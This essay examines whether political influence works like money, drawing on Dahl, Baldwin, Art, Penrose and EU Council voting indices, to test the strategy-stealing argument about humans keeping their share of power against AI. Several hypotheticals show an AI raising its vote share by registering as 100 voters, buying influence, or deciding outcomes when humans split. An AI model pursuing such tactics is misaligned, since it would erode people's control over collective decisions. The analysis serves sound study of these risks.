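Legislators already trade votes by promising to support each other's bills. This lets them give up influence over matters they care little about in return for influence over matters they care a lot about. But the trades also affect people who take no part in them.

Suppose three legislators each propose two local projects. Each project is worth £4 million to its own district and costs each of the other two districts £3 million, so without a deal it would lose by two votes to one. Each pair of legislators then agrees to pass one project from each of their districts. Each deal gives both partners' districts a net gain of £1 million and costs the third district £6 million. After all three deals, each district has gained £2 million from its own legislator's deals and lost £6 million from the deal between the other two. In 1973, the political scientists William Riker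 and Steven Brams called this kind of result the paradox of vote trading.

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl helped to develop, gives people a more orderly way to spend influence. Voters buy votes with credits, and the cost is the square of the number of votes, so one vote costs one credit and ten cost 100. The tenth vote alone costs 19 credits, which gives people a reason to buy many votes only on the questions they care about most. If everyone gets an equal budget for several questions, they can also save credits for later. In 2019 Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used a version of it to rank bills that were competing for money.

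Even here, a share of the votes can differ from a share of the credits. Suppose voters could pay in pounds, and an AI had £100 while humans had £9,900. If the humans formed 99 groups that spent £100 each, each group would get ten votes, the same as the AI, and humans would have 99% of the total. If the humans spent their money as a single voter, they would get about 99.5 votes to the AI's ten, or only 91%. The AI could also raise its share against the 99 groups from 1% to about 9% by registering as 100 voters with £1 each, which would give it 100 votes.

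Someone has to decide who counts as a separate voter, and that decision would affect how much influence everyone's money could buy. Giving each person an equal budget of credits would prevent the rich from buying more votes, but influence would then no longer depend on the resources people own.

### Power as a relation between people

The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the best-known reason for thinking that nobody owns power the way they own money. In 1957 he described power as a relation in which A gets B to do something that B would not otherwise do. A police officer who makes drivers turn off the road has power over them, but someone who stands on a street corner and commands them to keep to the right does not, because they would do so anyway.

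Dahl proposed measuring power by how much it changes the probability that someone does something. If students have a 10% chance of reading a book over the holidays, and their professor raises this to 40% by threatening to fail them, the professor's power over their reading is 0.3. The figure applies only to those students and that request. If the students came to want to fail, they might ignore the threat, and the professor would then lose power without losing anything she owned.

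François Chazel made a related objection to Parsons in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence* (1964). He argued that money is an instrument people use in their relations with each other, whereas power is itself a relation between superiors and subordinates.

Power is a relation, but influence could still work like a resource. Purchasing power is a relation too, as Baldwin points out. Crusoe could buy nothing until Friday arrived, however much money he had saved from the wreck. People can usually ignore this because almost everyone will accept money for almost anything that is on sale. The question is whether anything in politics is as widely accepted as money.

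The British philosopher Peter Morriss warned in 1987 against confusing power with the things that give it. Whisky can make people drunk because it contains alcohol, but that ability is not the alcohol itself. For example, anyone who treated Luxembourg's vote in 1958 as power would have credited the country with 1/17 of the total, even though its vote could not affect the result.

Resources are still useful evidence of power. A country with ten votes will usually have more power than one with two, and someone with a billion dollars will usually have more than someone with a hundred. But a count of resources needs to be checked against the situation in which people will use them. In 1981 Luxembourg had two votes in the Council and Denmark had three, yet both had the same voting power.

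### Baldwin and Art on force

Baldwin argued that power is always limited to particular people and particular matters. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), he used this to explain why countries that seem strong often fail to get their way. Their resources may not suit the situation, like a great bridge hand in a game of poker. Baldwin preferred this explanation to the view that these countries had the right resources but used them badly.

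The owner of an oil field can fairly easily exchange it for a factory, but a government that can deter a nuclear attack can't easily exchange that ability for leadership of the world's poorer countries. Some assets even become a handicap when the task changes, as in Baldwin's example of a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatens voters with nuclear weapons.

Economists call something fungible if people can easily use it for many purposes. *Power analysis* (Guzzini, 2010) explains that different kinds of power can be added into a single total only if they are highly fungible. Baldwin noted that before money existed, comparing 500,000 goods would have required 499,999 prices for each good. With money, each good needs only one price. Politics has no such standard, so a total that combined an army, a seat on a court and a newspaper's reputation would depend on the exchange rates someone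 chose.

Some international relations scholars replied that diplomats have often agreed on which countries are more powerful, so politics differs from economics only in degree. Guzzini answers that such rankings are conventions. They hold only while governments accept them, and any government can dispute them.

Robert Art, another political scientist, argued in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996) that military force is useful well beyond war. An ally that depends on American protection, for example, has a reason to cooperate with the United States on trade or money. Art also suggested that power becomes more fungible as a country gets more of it.

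Baldwin rejected this last idea. In *Power and International Relations*, he wrote that a rich person can buy more things than a poor person, but "not because a rich person's dollar is more fungible". He and Art continued the argument in 1999, Baldwin in *Force, fungibility, and influence* and Art in *Force and fungibility reconsidered*.

Baldwin seems right about the meaning of the word, but Art's point about allies is still important. A government that can offer protection has something to trade, but it must find an ally that wants protection and has something useful to offer, and the two must agree on terms. This is closer to barter than to spending money. A very powerful group can therefore often convert one kind of influence into another, but it may not get a predictable amount in return.

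Baldwin also doubted that people should want a political equivalent of money. A police officer's badge is useful only for police work, which protects everyone else. In a totalitarian state, membership of the ruling party can give someone power at work, in shops and even in other people's homes. A society could make the strategy-stealing argument more accurate by letting people buy and sell every kind of influence, but an unaligned AI with enough money could then buy that influence more easily.

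### Luck and silence

In 1980 the political theorist Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. People often get what they want because others happen to want it too. If all six countries in the 1958 Council had voted by tossing a coin, France would have been on the winning side in 42 of the 64 possible outcomes. Luxembourg would have been on the winning side in 32, even though its vote could never change the result. If Luxembourg had always agreed with France, it would have won as often as France but still had no power.

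It is difficult to tell from results alone whether people have kept their influence. AI systems might run a government for decades in ways its citizens liked, either because the citizens controlled the systems or because the systems' interests happened to match theirs. The difference would become clear only when the citizens and the systems disagreed.

A defender of the resource view can reply that some luck is reliable. The political scientist Keith Dowding used the term "systematic luck" for cases where a group's position in society leads others to serve its interests regularly. Business owners, for example, may get favourable policies without asking because governments want a strong economy. Guzzini agrees that an account of power should include such advantages, but notes that someone who benefits from an arrangement may have no control over it. Owners who relied on systematic luck would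 lose their benefits if the arrangement ended.

The American political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out in 1962 that power can also keep an issue from being raised. They described a professor who decides to criticise a college policy at the next faculty meeting but then stays silent, perhaps for fear of seeming disloyal. A record of the meeting would show no disagreement. The Banzhaf index also leaves out this kind of power because it counts only votes that take place. In the European Community, the Commission decided which proposals reached ministers, much as the superintendents in Romer and Rosenthal's model decided which budgets reached voters.

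Baldwin answers that suppressing an issue fits Dahl's definition, since one person is still changing what another does. Finding evidence of suppression is a harder problem, because the professor might have stayed silent after changing his mind. In 1971 Matthew Crenson tried to solve this by comparing neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. U.S. Steel dominated Gary and had done little openly to prevent a law. Crenson concluded that people's expectations of how the company would react had helped keep the issue off the agenda.

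The comparison isn't conclusive, because two towns can differ in many ways. But if Crenson was right, wealth can bring influence without being spent, which helps the case for treating influence as a resource. However, the several companies that shared East Chicago's steel industry seem to have had less influence over pollution policy than the one dominant company in Gary. Splitting an industry's ownership may therefore reduce its owners' total influence, whereas the strategy-stealing argument assumes that humans can divide their resources into 99 parts without losing anything.

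### Measuring, exchanging and adding up

Treating influence as a resource involves three separate claims: that people can measure it, that they can exchange it, and that they can add up shares of it and preserve them over time. Parsons tended to combine these claims, and his critics often reject all three together, but the evidence for each is very different.

People can measure influence where the rules are clear. In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed measuring it by the chance that a member's vote will decide the result if everyone votes at random, and Felsenthal and Machover favour this measure. In the 1958 Council this chance was 31% for France, 19% for Belgium and zero for Luxembourg. Critics object that real ministers don't vote at random. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the figures measure only the power that comes from the voting rule, and that nobody has found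 a satisfactory way to measure the rest.

People can exchange influence too, and sometimes put a price on it. Morriss imagined someone who will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and who knows nothing about how the members will vote. That person should be willing to pay up to £312,500 to cast France's vote, up to £187,500 for Belgium's and nothing for Luxembourg's. These prices apply to one vote on one proposal, and would differ for a buyer with more or less at stake.

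The strategy-stealing argument depends on people being able to add up shares of influence and preserve them, since it treats 99 shares of 1% as a lasting 99%. Measurement and exchange can help establish this, but neither is enough.

Different voters' influence can't simply be added up, even with a simple measure like Penrose's, which is the chance of deciding a vote. In 1958 France, West Germany and Belgium had separate chances of 31.25%, 31.25% and 18.75%, which add up to 81.25%. If they had agreed to always vote together, their chance as a group would have been 75%. The separate figures overlap because more than one country can be decisive on the same vote.

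The Banzhaf index avoids this problem by dividing each member's figure by the total, so that the shares always add up to 100%. But this hides changes in the total. If three people decide by majority, each has a 50% chance of casting a decisive vote, which falls to 25% if they must be unanimous. Their Banzhaf shares are one-third under both rules. Similarly, when Spain and Portugal joined the Community in 1986, Ireland's Banzhaf share rose from 4.1% to 4.6%, while its chance of deciding a vote fell from 5.1% to 5.0%.

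Influence is also hard to preserve. Luxembourg had two votes in the Council under every set of weights from 1973 to 1995. Its chance of deciding a vote was 2.0% in 1973, rose to 5.1% when Greece joined in 1981, and fell back to 2.0% in 1986. Luxembourg did nothing to cause these changes and could not have saved the extra influence it had in 1981.

Felsenthal and Machover explain some of the confusion by distinguishing two meanings of voting power. It can mean influence over whether a proposal passes, which is what Penrose measured, or a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide among themselves. The Shapley–Shubik index, introduced in 1954, measures power in the second sense, and *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* interprets it this way for today's Council. Coleman objected in 1971 that most collective decisions have no prize to divide. When a legislature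 passes a law, for example, the law applies to everyone.

Taylor's theorem is also about dividing a prize, so it doesn't show how much influence a group will have over a law.

A vote among the hundred equal groups in Christiano's example shows the difference. Suppose each group has one vote and a proposal needs 51 to pass. If everyone votes at random, each group has about an 8% chance of being decisive, and these chances add up to almost 800%. If 51 groups agree to always vote together, they control every result. The other 49 still have 49% of the votes, but their chance of deciding anything falls to zero. If they copy the winners by forming their own bloc, that bloc will lose every vote on which the two disagree.

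Together, the 99 human groups could outvote the AI on any proposal. But if they split into camps of 50 and 49, the AI's single vote would decide every proposal that the larger camp supported and the smaller one opposed.
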